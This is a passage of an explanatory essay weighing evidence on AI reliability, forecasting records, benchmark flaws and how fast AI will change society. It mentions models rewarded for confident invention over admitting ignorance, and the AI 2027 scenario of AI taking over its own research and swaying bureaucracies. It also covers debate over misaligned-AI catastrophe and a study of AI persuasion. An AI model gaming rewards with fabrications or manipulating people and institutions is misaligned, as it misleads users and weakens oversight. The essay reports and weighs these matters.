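| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 h | a little over 1 h | about 0.1 |

Ord considered 0.25 close enough to 0.32, given the noise, but noise is a less convincing explanation for the later ratios. The models do worse than Ord's formula predicts on tasks shorter than their 50% horizon and better on longer ones.

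In February 2026, Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate. A new analysis of METR's data had added a parameter, k, for how the failure rate changes during a task. A k of 1 means a constant rate, and every model had a k below 1, so the rate falls as the task goes on. At a typical k of 0.6, the predicted ratio between the two horizons is 0.32 raised to the power 1/0.6, or about 0.15. People doing the same tasks have a k of about 0.37, which gives a ratio of only 0.05, so a large gap between the horizons is not unique to machines. Ord notes that a person with the same 50% horizon as a model would do worse than the model on very short tasks and better on very long ones.

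The errors aren't independent either. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. If every attempt had an independent 50% chance, it would succeed six times out of six on only about one task in 64. What the task requires seems to matter more than bad luck. This counts against LeCun's formula but fits Marcus's view that models fail on particular kinds of problem.

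METR's March analysis is a reason for caution about the exact ratios of 80% to 50% horizons, because the fitted curve is very sensitive to occasional failures on easy tasks. When the analyst counted Opus 4.6 as passing every task under 15 minutes, its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours and its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, which would put the ratio above 0.2. Without the tasks that METR has made public, the 50% horizon would be about seven hours instead of 12.

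The longest horizons also rest on little data. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks to 228, of which 31 would take a person eight hours or more. It had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. In May it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The tasks are also clearly specified, and software can score the results. Most jobs are messier, and METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks.

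Much useful work needs a success rate closer to 99%, and nobody knows how long a task today's models can manage at that rate. For a model with a 12-hour 50% horizon, a constant failure rate implies a 99% horizon of about ten minutes. With k at 0.6, it is under a minute. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks to measure them. Critics are describing a real weakness when they complain that an agent can do half a day's work and then fail at something trivial.

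### The Illusion of Thinking

In June 2025 Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published what looked like proof of a harder limit. Their paper, *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models, which developers train to write out long working before they answer. It used four puzzles that could be made gradually harder. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

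The researchers ran each puzzle 25 times per model at each level of difficulty, allowing up to 64,000 tokens. On easy puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better. On moderately hard ones, the reasoning models did better. On the hardest, both kinds fell to almost zero. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks, which take 31 moves, but began to fail at eight, which take 255. As the puzzles neared the difficulty at which the models collapsed, the reasoning models wrote out less reasoning, though they were well under the token limit. When the researchers put the solution procedure in the prompt, so that a model only had to carry it out, the models still collapsed at about the same difficulty.

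A reply, *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), soon appeared. Its acknowledgements credit Claude Opus with "the bulk of the writing". It objected that some puzzles were impossible and that the scoring counted a failure to type out a very long answer as a failure to reason. It recommended accepting other kinds of answer, such as a short program instead of a list of moves.

The complaint about impossible puzzles is right. In River Crossing, pairs of people have to cross a river without anyone being left in the wrong company. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, so a score of zero there means nothing. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed with three pairs, which take only 11 moves. The complaint about length explains only part of the result. In Tower of Hanoi, fifteen disks need 32,767 moves, which wouldn't fit in 64,000 tokens, but the 255 moves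 for eight disks would.

Each extra disk doubles the number of moves, which helps explain why accuracy collapses so sharply. If a model had a 1% chance of making an error on each move, it would solve the puzzle 73% of the time with five disks, 8% with eight and 0.003% with ten. LeCun's formula suits this test well because a single illegal move ruins the answer. But the actual errors were more erratic. Claude got past move 100 without a mistake with ten disks, yet made its first mistake before move 50 with 12.

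Shojaee and colleagues suspect that Claude did so badly at River Crossing because examples of the puzzle are rare on the web. That fits Marcus's view of neural networks, as does the models' failure to benefit from being given a procedure. But the researchers acknowledge that their puzzles represent "a narrow slice of reasoning tasks", and they tested models from early 2025. Their results can't establish a limit on later models without evidence that the cause persists.

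### Why models make things up

Hallucinations, or fluent falsehoods, are the most familiar kind of unreliability. Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

Kalai and colleagues trace such errors to both stages of training. A birthday follows no pattern, so a model can't work it out from other facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, they expect a model to make up at least 20% of birthdays after the first stage. The reasoning comes from a standard way of estimating what a sample has missed. If many facts appear only once, many others probably don't appear at all.

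More generally, they prove that a model's rate of false statements is at least about twice the rate at which it would misjudge statements in a test with equal numbers of true and false ones, with some small corrections. This is because a model that produces only true statements must in effect be able to tell them from plausible false ones. The proof applies to any system that closely fits the distribution of text, whether or not it predicts the next word, and it holds even if all the text is true.

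Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but most tests discourage it. A right answer gets one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both get none, so a model that guesses always scores at least as well as one that abstains. Kalai and colleagues want the main tests to penalise wrong answers. If a wrong answer lost three points, guessing would raise a model's expected score only if its chance of being right, p, was above 75%, which is when p − 3(1 − p) > 0.

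This explanation suits OpenAI, because it blames tests used across the industry. But OpenAI chooses its own training rewards and could penalise confident errors without waiting for anyone else. The human raters whose preferences guide some of the training are another cause of these errors. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that raters often prefer confident answers to hedged ones, so a model can get a higher reward for inventing something than for admitting ignorance.

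*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* also holds that some baseline rate of hallucination is unavoidable. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can avoid hallucination on all possible inputs. This limit is real but weak, because it doesn't determine how often a model will be wrong about the questions people ask. A model that always replied "I don't know" would never say anything false, but it would be useless. Developers can choose something in between, because models have some information about their own uncertainty. *The System Hallucination Scale* also cites evidence that larger models are reasonably good at judging how likely they are to be right on multiple-choice questions.

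### What the critics keep

The fact that a language model predicts the next word doesn't by itself show that it can't reason or plan, but most of the critics' concerns don't depend on that argument. *In defense of stochastic parrots* keeps the label but grants that the models are useful to millions of people. It argues that this usefulness is what makes them dangerous in schools, where students use them to avoid the effort of learning. Gyges, who thinks the label is wrong, makes almost the same point. Students handing in machine-written essays is a problem only because the models can write them, and governments gain from using language models for surveillance only because the models work.

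Critics still have a strong case about reliability, but how much it matters in practice depends on how long it takes to check the work. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of correctly doing a job that would take a person an hour. If checking takes ten minutes and the person redoes the failures, the job takes 22 minutes on average. If checking takes 50 minutes, the average is 62, which is slower than working without the model. Hallucinations make checking slower because plausible falsehoods take longer to catch than obvious ones.

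## Who has predicted AI progress better?

People who expect rapid AI progress and people who doubt it both often quote the other side's failed predictions. A fair comparison needs dated claims with checkable outcomes. The table lists some of the best known. Several verdicts come from *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly review in which Taylor also marks her own mistakes, and from AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026).

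| Claim | Date | Author | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep learning will beat radiologists within five years, so stop training them | 2016 | Geoffrey Hinton | Wrong |
| Image generators won't follow five detailed prompts by June 2025 | June 2022 | Vitor, a blog commenter | Wrong |
| AI will be smarter than any one person by about the end of 2025 | April 2024 | Elon Musk | Wrong |
| AI will manage eight of ten hard tasks by the end of 2027 | December 2024 | Miles Brundage, against Gary Marcus | Open |
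| AI will be writing 90% of code in three to six months | March 2025 | Dario Amodei | Wrong |
| A detailed path for AI progress during 2025 | April 2025 | *AI 2027* | Too fast; reality moved at about 65% of the pace |
| No single system will manage more than four of the ten tasks by the end of 2025 | 2025 | Gary Marcus | Right |
| Progress is slowing and will stall | Autumn 2025 | The magazine n+1 | Wrong so far; no deadline given |
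| Flaws in how image generators combine parts will still be easy to find at the end of 2027 | Mid-2025 | Gary Marcus | Open |

### After GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and some critics took it as a sign that progress was running out. That autumn n+1 wrote that AI's "dizzying pace of improvement, already slowing with the release of GPT-5, will stall". Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* points out that Gemini 3, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 all came out within weeks.

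Later results are worse for n+1's prediction of a stall. METR's time horizons kept lengthening after GPT-5, although the longest are uncertain. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a Capabilities Index, on which the best score rose from 150 with GPT-5 to 167 with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. That is about 16 points a year, compared with Epoch's estimate of 14 or 15 for the trend since 2024. A stall could still come, but there was no sign of one in the year after the prediction.

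Marcus is harder to score. In an October 2025 lecture, reported in R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* (2026), he argued that the gains from scaling models up with more data and computing power had already begun to fade. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten, apparently Marcus himself, wrote that his main claim in 2022 was that more training data alone would not solve hallucinations or reasoning, and that this still seemed true. Another reader objected that models now handle all the examples Marcus had once used to show that GPT-2 couldn't reason.

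Both of them may be right. According to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), probably no leading company had done a much larger training run than the one for GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, though the project stresses how uncertain this is. If it is true, models kept improving for a year without much larger training runs. Marcus could then be right about scaling, but anyone who concluded from this that progress would stop would be wrong.

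The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys specialists and people with a strong forecasting record, concluded in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert, too, is substantially underestimating progress.

### The raven, the fox and the basketball

In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander predicted that image generators would soon learn to follow complicated instructions. DALL-E 2, which had just come out, tended to put the lipstick on the astronaut when asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick. Vitor replied that getting such details right would take a real internal model of the world, and that the problem looked as hard as solving AI as a whole.

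Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* gives the terms of their $100 bet. On 1 June 2025, the best available model would get ten attempts at each of five prompts. One prompt asked for a library scene in stained glass, in which a raven perches on a woman's shoulder and holds a key in its mouth. Alexander would win if, for at least three of the prompts, at least one of the ten pictures was right in every detail.

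Alexander declared victory after three months. Readers protested, and Surge AI, a company that labels data for AI developers, asked its staff to judge. They credited him with succeeding on one prompt out of five, and on two when they tried again with DALL-E 3 in January 2024. Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) had shown a community estimate of 90% that Surge would declare the bet won in 2023. On the final day GPT-4o got all five right, and Gwern, the judge both men had agreed on, ruled for Alexander.

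So Alexander was right about three years and badly wrong about three months, which is a common pattern among optimists.

The terms were generous, because ten attempts can hide a lot of failures. A model that draws a prompt correctly only one time in five still has a good chance of succeeding at least once in ten:

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

Alexander says GPT-4o got every prompt right on its first try, which was better than it had to do. But he reports that it failed a harder prompt for a fox in lipstick with a basketball, a newspaper and the raven.

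In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus agreed that Alexander had won the bet and said he had always thought it was stupid. Developers can train on prompts once they are public, so success on the bet's five prompts shows little about the general skill. Marcus asked the same model for five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a five-legged dog and a bear with three heads, and it failed four times in a row. He predicted that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027. "Easy" is vague, but he said he had found half a dozen in less than an hour, which would be a reasonable standard.

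### Marcus's own bets

Marcus has trouble finding people to bet against him. *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong* (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022) offered Musk a bet in a magazine column. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, Marcus (2026) says he later offered Musk a million-dollar bet over Musk's forecast of April 2024, and another over Musk's forecast of 31 August 2026 that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Musk replied to neither of the million-dollar offers.

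Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, did take a bet with Marcus. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, by Marcus and Brundage, lists ten tasks. An ordinary adult could do some of them, such as following the plot of a new film and knowing when to laugh. Others need an expert, such as writing a persuasive legal brief without inventing cases. The hardest are writing Pulitzer-calibre books and Oscar-calibre screenplays and making Nobel-calibre discoveries, with little or no human help. If AI can do eight of the ten by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. If not, Brundage will give $20,000 to one Marcus chooses.

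At those odds, Brundage needed to be more than 91% sure of winning (20,000 / 22,000) for the bet to be worth taking. In January 2025, the 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17% chance of winning.

The scoring also favours Marcus. AI may fail at only two tasks, so it has to manage at least one of the Pulitzer, Oscar and Nobel tasks. Marcus would win even if AI could follow any film, write any brief and produce long programs without bugs, but failed at those three. His winning would therefore be weak evidence about how useful AI had become, though he would find it very hard to explain away a loss.

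The judges have not yet ruled on any of the ten tasks. *On Progress Toward AGI*, a forum thread, quotes Marcus as saying at the release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of them. Taylor thought at the end of 2025 that AI could perhaps pass the one about reading novels. Marcus's count may also be too strict for the bet, because under its terms the judges can credit a task that is feasible at modest cost even if nobody has demonstrated it.

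### Where the optimists went wrong

Hinton's forecast about radiologists is probably the one sceptics quote most. In 2016 he combined a claim about what software would be able to do with advice to stop training radiologists, and the advice has proved much worse than the claim. Mounk, in *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists*, cites studies in which AI matches very skilled doctors at interpreting complicated test results, but concedes that medical practice has changed little. A hospital that stopped training radiologists in 2016 would have run short of them however good the software was.

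Amodei's forecast came due in September 2025, and Taylor marks it "False in the relevant sense". She adds that lines of code aren't a relevant measure, since a program can write most of the lines while a person does most of the thinking. Even by that measure he was early. Anthropic, which he runs, said in June 2026 that Claude had written over 80% of its merged code the month before. That was still short of the 90% he had forecast, eight months after his deadline and at a company with a strong incentive to use the product. But the share had risen from the low single digits in early 2025, so he was right about the direction.

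*AI 2027* is a more useful case because AI Futures Project made many predictions in it and then graded them. The scenario follows AI from 2025 until it takes over AI research. For each quantity, the group compared the actual speed of progress with the predicted speed. For example, taking 12 months to reach a level predicted to take eight would count as two-thirds of the predicted pace. The group estimated that overall progress in 2025 was roughly 65% as fast as predicted.

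Results varied widely around that average. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real faults in software, the scenario predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It rose to 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. The leading company's revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly above the forecast of $18 billion. Progress on coding time horizons was on schedule by one comparison and at 66% of the predicted pace by another, because the original graph contained an error.

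The result also depends on how the predictions are averaged. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The authors prefer the lower figure because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which they think is a weaker indicator of how capable AI is becoming.

In August 2026 the same team regraded the scenario in *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) and estimated that events were moving at 70–90% of the predicted pace. They had dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the one that went so badly, so the new figure doesn't show that progress sped up. Their largest error was now about public concern, which had hardly changed according to a survey. They had also predicted that China's government would merge the country's AI projects by mid-2026, which had not happened.

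The forecasters graded their own predictions, though they published the numbers. They had predicted extremely fast progress, so 65% of that pace is still fast. If progress keeps to 75% of the predicted pace, they calculate that AI will fully automate coding in mid-2027. This assumes that the later, stranger part of the forecast will be as reliable as the first year was, but a correct prediction about software revenue is weak evidence about superintelligence.

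Some earlier forecasts from the same circle underestimated AI progress. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, published a five-year forecast in 2021 that Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* praises as almost entirely right. (Alexander, who writes the blog, also worked on *AI 2027*.) Kokotajlo expected AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, and it did in 2022. He also expected a rise in AI propaganda that didn't happen. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast put transformative AI three decades away, partly because she assumed that better methods would make training about 30% more efficient each year. According to a retrospective quoted by a commenter on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, the real figure was about 200%. At that rate, training becomes more than 200 times as efficient over five years, compared with about four times at 30%.

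### What 421 forecasters got right

People who get quoted are a poor sample, so a survey with fixed questions is better evidence. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores 421 people's predictions for the end of 2025. Most of them worked in or studied AI, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
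|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

The forecasters did well on most of the benchmarks and much worse on real-world outcomes. They gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the danger that its models help people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and it did. They also underestimated revenue, which was nearly double what they expected. That error is evidence against the view that enthusiasts always exaggerate, since few groups could have been more enthusiastic than this one.

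### Why a higher score settles less than it seems to

Forecasters are best at predicting benchmark scores, but the scores can mislead. Their missed forecast for SWE-bench is an example. Epoch AI, writing about the survey, was puzzled that scores had stopped near 81%. It doubted that faulty questions were the cause, because it estimated the error rate at 5–10%. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems, out of the benchmark's 500, that models often failed. The Decoder reported that at least 59.4% of the audited problems (about 82, or 16% of the whole benchmark) had tests that rejected correct solutions.

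A model that fixed every fault properly might therefore have scored well below 100%, and perhaps below the 88% that forecasters expected. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, which raises their scores. Nobody knows how far the two effects cancel out. In September 2026 Epoch rated the benchmark "Flawed". A forecast that looked too optimistic in January may have predicted the models' ability well, because the benchmark was a poor measure of it.

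Test software can matter even more. ARC-AGI-3 puts a model in unfamiliar puzzle environments, all of which people can solve, and makes it work out what to do by acting. When the ARC Prize foundation released the test in March 2026, the best model scored under 1%. On 3 September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% without a custom adapter and 99.9% with one (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*).

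The difference came from the harness, the software that shows the model each puzzle and passes on its moves. The standard harness works the same way for every company's models. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the other harness keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compresses long conversations, so the model can reuse what it has already worked out.

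The lower score is the right one for comparing Astra with its rivals, while the higher one better shows what the model can do with the memory features OpenAI built for it. OpenAI announced the higher score, and Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6 Astra*, noticed that there was no published result for Claude Fable 5 to compare it with. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, found that the company had also changed several of its reported figures within about a day of publishing them.

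Even 62.7% is a huge gain in six months. ARC Prize, which designed the test, had expected AI to keep needing many more moves than people to solve a puzzle, but with the second harness, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

A test stops being informative once models score near the top. The best score on FrontierMath's hardest tier rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026, on a corrected set of problems, and Epoch then declared the tier saturated. Researchers respond by writing harder tests, so critics can always point to one that models fail and enthusiasts to one they have just passed. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, 2026) argues that passing more tests would not show general intelligence, which it defines as flexible competence in new situations. This argument is reasonable for fixed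 tests but weaker for ARC-AGI-3, which was designed to present new situations.

### Who gets scored

AI Forecast Ledger counts one success among its five settled forecasts, a gold medal for AI at the International Mathematical Olympiad. But it deliberately collects the "loudest" predictions, which are mostly extreme. Taylor also finds that most forecasts for 2025 overestimated AI, and warns that people who make notable short-term predictions tend to expect AI to impress them. The same bias works against sceptics when their opponents choose the quotations. Transformer, for example, picked the sentence in n+1 because it was proved wrong so quickly.

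Many critics make no dated predictions, so they have no forecasting record to judge. Bender's argument that form alone can't yield meaning is about what is possible in principle, so the timing of AI releases doesn't affect it. A critic who objects to the pay of data workers doesn't need to forecast anything. But a critic who says the technology is about to hit a wall is making a forecast, and should give a date. In *I'm Offering Scott Alexander a Wager About AI's Effects*, deBoer refuses to treat predictions as evidence, yet offers a three-year bet because he thinks nobody will take scepticism seriously otherwise.

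Sceptics' predictions are also easier to get right over short periods. Someone who predicts each January that AGI won't arrive that year will be right every year until it does. Marcus's correct prediction for 2025 deserves credit for being precise, but he was predicting that something very difficult wouldn't happen within months.

Forecasts given as probabilities can be scored. The Brier score, a standard measure, is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. Anthropic has said it expects AI that matches Nobel laureates in most fields by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance at about 6%, while giving the company credit for making a prediction at all. If the deadline passes without such a system, a forecast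 of 6% scores 0.0036, one of 1% scores 0.0001 and one of 90% scores 0.81. A single event can expose overconfidence, but it takes many forecasts to show whether 6% or 1% was the better estimate. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) made ten forecasts for the year, two in each of five subjects, pairing a task with about an 80% chance of success and a harder one with about 20%. A well-calibrated forecaster should see about four of the five easier tasks done and one of the five harder ones.

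### From capability to AGI

People who expected AI capabilities to improve steadily have predicted progress better than those who expected a stall, though they made their worst mistakes about dates and how quickly an AI skill would change a job. It therefore makes sense to plan for noticeably better models in the next year or two, and to distrust claims that a particular profession is about to vanish.

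One result in the survey is a reason not to judge AGI forecasts by short-term accuracy. Epoch AI compared people who expected machines to surpass humans at everything by 2030 with people who expected it later, and found their forecasts for 2025 about equally accurate. The two groups can agree on next year's scores and still disagree by decades about AGI because they disagree about how much the scores mean.

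People also use "AGI" to mean different things. R&D World reports that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said AI had already achieved AGI, by which he meant that an agent could create a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He said there was zero chance of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said he was "70 to 80% there".

Most forecasts of AGI itself have not come due. "Situational Awareness", a widely read 2024 essay, predicted AGI by 2027. In *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), a reader graded its main predictions and found three on track, one clearly wrong (that openly available models would fade), two open and two too early to judge. Musk's latest forecast, the Brundage bet and Marcus's prediction about image generators all fall due on 31 December 2027.

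## Will capable AI change society in years or decades?

Someone who expects AI to keep improving quickly may still expect ordinary life to change slowly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) distinguishes takeoff, the speed at which capabilities improve, from diffusion, the speed at which those capabilities change the economy. AI might improve too fast for governments to keep up while most businesses carried on as before. Businesses might also adopt modest improvements so fast that the economy changed without a major advance in AI.

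### From the laboratory to the factory floor

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the best-known case for slow change in April 2025, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because it has to pass through four stages and something limits the speed of each. Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for the World Bank, also suggests how to measure progress at each stage:

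| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What limits its speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | Trials of whether it helps people work | Unreliability; the need to learn from real use |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning curves; safety |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Organisations, laws and norms change slowly |

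Narayanan and Kapoor explain the limit on products by comparing chess with driving. The program AlphaZero became better at chess than any human within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved through practice, but this took more than two decades because developers could let each version drive only where it was reasonably safe.

An example from hospitals shows why caution slows the adoption of AI. Epic, a hospital software company, had a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in use. The tool relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, at which point the prediction was no longer useful.

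People can also adopt a tool without using it much. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours involved it. This use raised labour productivity by an estimated 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. Both ends of that range imply that an hour with AI produced about a quarter more than an hour without it. Despite this large gain per hour, the effect on the whole economy is small, at least until people use AI for much more of the day.

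Adaptation was the slow part of electrification. Factory owners gained little from electric power until they rebuilt their factories around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and managed workers. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, the benefits hardly showed in productivity statistics.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends least on the limit on methods, since they think AI's effects would be gradual even if methods improved arbitrarily fast. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they wrote that readers who adopted their view after the disappointment of GPT-5 might not have understood it. By the same reasoning, a spectacular new model isn't evidence against their view, which has to be tested at the later stages.

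### Automating research first

AI 2027 argues that AI companies can avoid most of the delays that slow adoption in other industries, because they don't have to persuade a hospital or rebuild a factory before using a new model in their own research. In its scenario, AI first takes over AI research and improves until it far surpasses people. It then helps reduce the delays in other industries, for example by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape.

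In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) estimated how fast AI would advance if it could do all the coding in AI research by March 2027. They assumed no increase in the computing power used for training. For each milestone, they estimated how long people alone would need to reach the next one and how much AI would speed them up.

| Milestone | Median date | Time people alone would need to reach the next | Speed of research, compared with people alone |
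|---|---|---|---|
| AI matches the best human coder, faster and cheaply | March 2027 (assumed) | 4 years | 5 times |
| AI matches the best human AI researcher, faster and cheaply | July 2027 | 19 years | 25 times |
| AI is vastly better than the best AI researcher | November 2027 | 95 years | 250 times |
| AI is vastly better than people at every cognitive task | April 2028 | – | 2,000 times |

The forecast fits about 118 years of human research into 13 months.

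At the first milestone, Kokotajlo and Lifland expect coding to go about 100 times faster but research as a whole only five times faster, because people still have to choose experiments and wait for them to run. A simple formula shows how much the remaining work matters. If AI removes a share *a* of the time research takes, and the rest goes at its old speed, then

speed-up = 1 / (1 − a)

AI must cut the time required by 80% for a fivefold speed-up, 96% for a 25-fold one, and 99.6% for a 250-fold one. The formula leaves out gains from choosing experiments better. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* points out that AI 2027's automated researchers watch experiments closely enough to stop failures early, which frees computing power for the rest. Even so, a company could automate most of its research and still be far from an intelligence explosion.

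Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledge that the forecast is very uncertain. Their 80% range for the final milestone runs from June 2027 to after 2100, and in December 2025 they added a note that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement. Scott Alexander, who worked on the scenario, had already told readers of Astral Codex Ten to treat it as roughly an 80th-percentile fast case. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) then put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the earlier model, partly because the team now expected less help from AI before that point.

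Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the main bottlenecks lie outside the AI, so an AI can't remove them by improving its own design. A more capable model doesn't give its developer access to patient records that a hospital refuses to share. This is a good answer for medicine and law, but a much weaker one for AI research, where the developer owns the computers and can run most of the experiments itself.

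### Eager users and quick learners

In July 2025, Alexander and his colleagues replied in AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that the most aggressive users will set the pace of adoption, while Narayanan and Kapoor had studied the most conservative. Hospitals still had no good AI tool for predicting sepsis, but one study found that 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for institutional approval.

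Narayanan and Kapoor think such figures mix serious uses with mundane ones. They cite an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but the tasks included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The two surveys almost certainly did not ask the same question. Access is also a poor guide to use. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of its users chose one on any given day.

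Eager companies don't always win, either. Cruise put self-driving cars on the road more aggressively than Waymo, had a worse safety record and lost its licence. But regulators can respond to car crashes because they happen in public, whereas an AI company needs no licence to use its own model for research. The objection is therefore strongest for AI companies, the users who matter most to AI 2027's forecast. The AI 2027 team also expect armed forces to adopt AI quickly, and Narayanan and Kapoor left military AI out of their essay.

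Alexander and his colleagues also deny that AI must learn as slowly as self-driving cars did. Some teenagers drive passably after 10 or 20 hours of practice, and future AI might need as little data as they do, or less. A reader who has taught people to ride motorcycles was unconvinced, because beginners may be reusing abilities that evolution gave them, which would make the comparison with AI unfair. For example, a rider turns right by first steering slightly left, and beginners do this without being told and without noticing.

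Some learners, such as teenagers, don't need two decades, but learning from fewer examples doesn't make each example arrive sooner. A drug trial that has to follow patients for five years will take five years, however quickly an AI system can learn from the results.

### Is superintelligence a meaningful idea?

Narayanan and Kapoor think the usual concept of superintelligence is incoherent because minds don't fall on a single scale. They prefer to discuss power, the ability to change the world, which people have increased with tools and can increase further with AI.

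Alexander and his colleagues answer with a spoof paper from 2017, which used the same kind of reasoning to argue that no machine could be larger than a person. A jumbo jet is plainly larger than a person, even though "larger" might mean taller, heavier or greater in volume. Similarly, Mozart was certainly cleverer than a tree shrew, even if there may be no answer to whether he was cleverer than Einstein. Alexander and his colleagues are right that a vague word can describe a large difference.

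Narayanan and Kapoor make a stronger argument when they predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people with simple tools at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think luck and missing information limit how well anyone can do these tasks, and that skilled people are already close to the limit. Alexander and his colleagues reply that someone in 1980 might have set the limit at professional pundits, before the psychologist Philip Tetlock identified "superforecasters" who did better. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that people improve as their tools do, and say this was their point, since better AI also helps the people it is compared with.

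In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint, Hackenburg and colleagues reported that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. The result counts against the prediction but doesn't refute it. Narayanan and Kapoor had objected in advance to tests that use donations, because people often give to charity willingly. A decisive experiment would have AI talk people into doing something that harmed them, and few ethics committees would approve that.

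### Speculative risks

Narayanan and Kapoor also want policymakers to treat some risks as speculative, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, until better measurements ruled out an impact. No measurement can rule out nuclear war, so they don't call that risk speculative. They consider the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned AI speculative, like the asteroid risk.

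Alexander and his colleagues doubt that the distinction works. Skilled forecasters' estimates of the yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war have differed by a factor of ten, and unknown facts, such as a government's plans, could settle that question too. Narayanan and Kapoor also worry that AI will erode social trust, though nobody has a precise model of that risk. Alexander and his colleagues add that even if the distinction worked, it would be a bad reason to wait. In early March 2020, some people thought a Covid pandemic unlikely because the prediction depended on unproven assumptions.

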